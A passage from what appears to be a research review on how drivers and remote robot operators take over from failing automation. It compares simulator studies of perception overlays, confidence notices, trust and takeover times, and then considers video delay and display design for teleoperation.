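Operators in the slalom got no prompt to take over before a wrong turn. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a similar situation. Each driver encountered six hazards that a simulated car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car never prompted the driver to take over.

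Some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. Others saw a green line showing the car's planned path, both overlays, or neither. During a failure, the hazard could lack a box, or the green line could run straight through it. The overlays included no confidence score, so drivers had to notice the mismatch themselves.

Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of cases, and the type of overlay had no significant direct effect on the success rate. Wang and colleagues argue that the overlays helped indirectly, by improving drivers' awareness of the situation. Any gain in time was probably small. Compared with no overlay, the boxes raised awareness ratings by 0.61 points, and each point was associated with taking over 0.16 seconds earlier, which implies a gain of about 0.1 seconds. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later at night than during the day.

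Wang and colleagues calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlays, so they could easily have missed a useful one. Just after the car had failed to handle a hazard, drivers' trust ratings were 15.5 points higher with the planned path and 20.8 points higher with both overlays than with no overlay. This is worrying because the planned path made a failing car seem more trustworthy without clearly improving takeovers.

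Two other recent experiments add little evidence of faster takeovers. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports that an explanatory interface didn't significantly reduce takeover time in a simulator study with 64 participants. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested an uncertainty alert that came before the takeover request. Their 60 online participants rated preparedness and notice time higher with the alert, but these ratings don't show that they took over sooner.

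### Warnings that are usually false

*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) examined whether people take over before anything goes wrong. The 34 participants sat in a moving simulator while a car drove itself along a highway for 32 minutes. At 16 points, the car might drift out of its lane. A notice of reduced confidence meant that drivers should be especially vigilant, but didn't require them to take over.

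The researchers varied how often a notice preceded a real failure and whether drivers could see why the car was drifting. Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift when notices seldom preceded a failure and they couldn't see the cause. Some drivers also responded later under these conditions. Late responses were less common when every notice preceded a failure.

Drivers who ignored mostly false notices weren't necessarily making a mistake, because many of their early takeovers would have been unnecessary. The late responses are more concerning, since those drivers were slow when they did need to take over. However, the experiment also varied how dangerous the drift would be, which left only about four people in each of eight combinations of conditions, so the result is best treated as a warning about what might happen.

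### What changes when the driver is somewhere else?

A remote operator could gain much more time from a display than these drivers did. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Drivers often respond to a request, so they don't have to work out whether there is a problem. The operator in the earlier teleoperation example had no request and took 25 seconds.

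A slightly faster takeover also matters more at higher speeds. In seven seconds, a car at 70 mph travels 219 m, while the slalom robot at its top speed travels 0.84 m. Taking over a quarter of a second sooner could keep a car from hitting something, but would rarely matter with such a slow robot. The robot's operator would benefit more from learning about a problem several seconds earlier and having time to look around before taking over.

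A display is more useful to remote operators because they lack bodily cues. A driver may feel a wheel slip or the car start to drift, but a remote operator has to infer this from the video. A reading of jolts or position error could partly replace these cues. The drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study also lacked them because the simulator didn't move, but they still had a wide view of the road.

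A direct view doesn't always reveal how well the automation is working either. Drivers without the heartbeat display could see the fog, but their trust barely changed as it thickened. A remote operator has even less information when a laser scanner becomes noisy, because the video may still look normal, in which case the display is the only early sign of trouble.

But a robot operator may be unable to check whether the reading is right. A driver who sees confidence drop can look around for the cause, which is harder through a narrow camera view. If the robot is mostly reliable, many warnings will also be false. Tijerina and colleagues saw the fewest early takeovers under these two conditions, so operators could be least likely to act on a display in the situations where they need it most.

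Delayed video is another problem that a confidence display can't solve. If information takes half a second to reach the operator and a command takes another half second to return, the robot responds one second after the problem begins, even if the operator reacts instantly. That delay is nearly four times the average head start in Kunze and colleagues' experiment. If the connection freezes, the display may also keep showing high confidence after the robot has got into trouble. The display should show how old the reading is, or go blank when updates stop.

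Remote operators also lose more than pilots or drivers when they glance at the display, because the video may be their only view of the robot's surroundings. Placing the confidence reading beside the video should shorten the glances, but operators still have to interpret the reading.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants used automated advice to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a task. They used the advice more accurately when the automation was more transparent, but information about its confidence didn't improve their accuracy. Choosing a vehicle is different from steering one, but both require judging when the automation is likely to be wrong, so the result is another reason not to expect too much from confidence figures.

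The driving experiments provide even less evidence about hand-backs. Kunze and colleagues' drive ended with the takeover, and Wang and colleagues skipped the rest of each failure once the driver had taken over successfully. Their drivers never had to decide when the car was ready to drive again, but a remote operator may have to make that decision several times in a single run.
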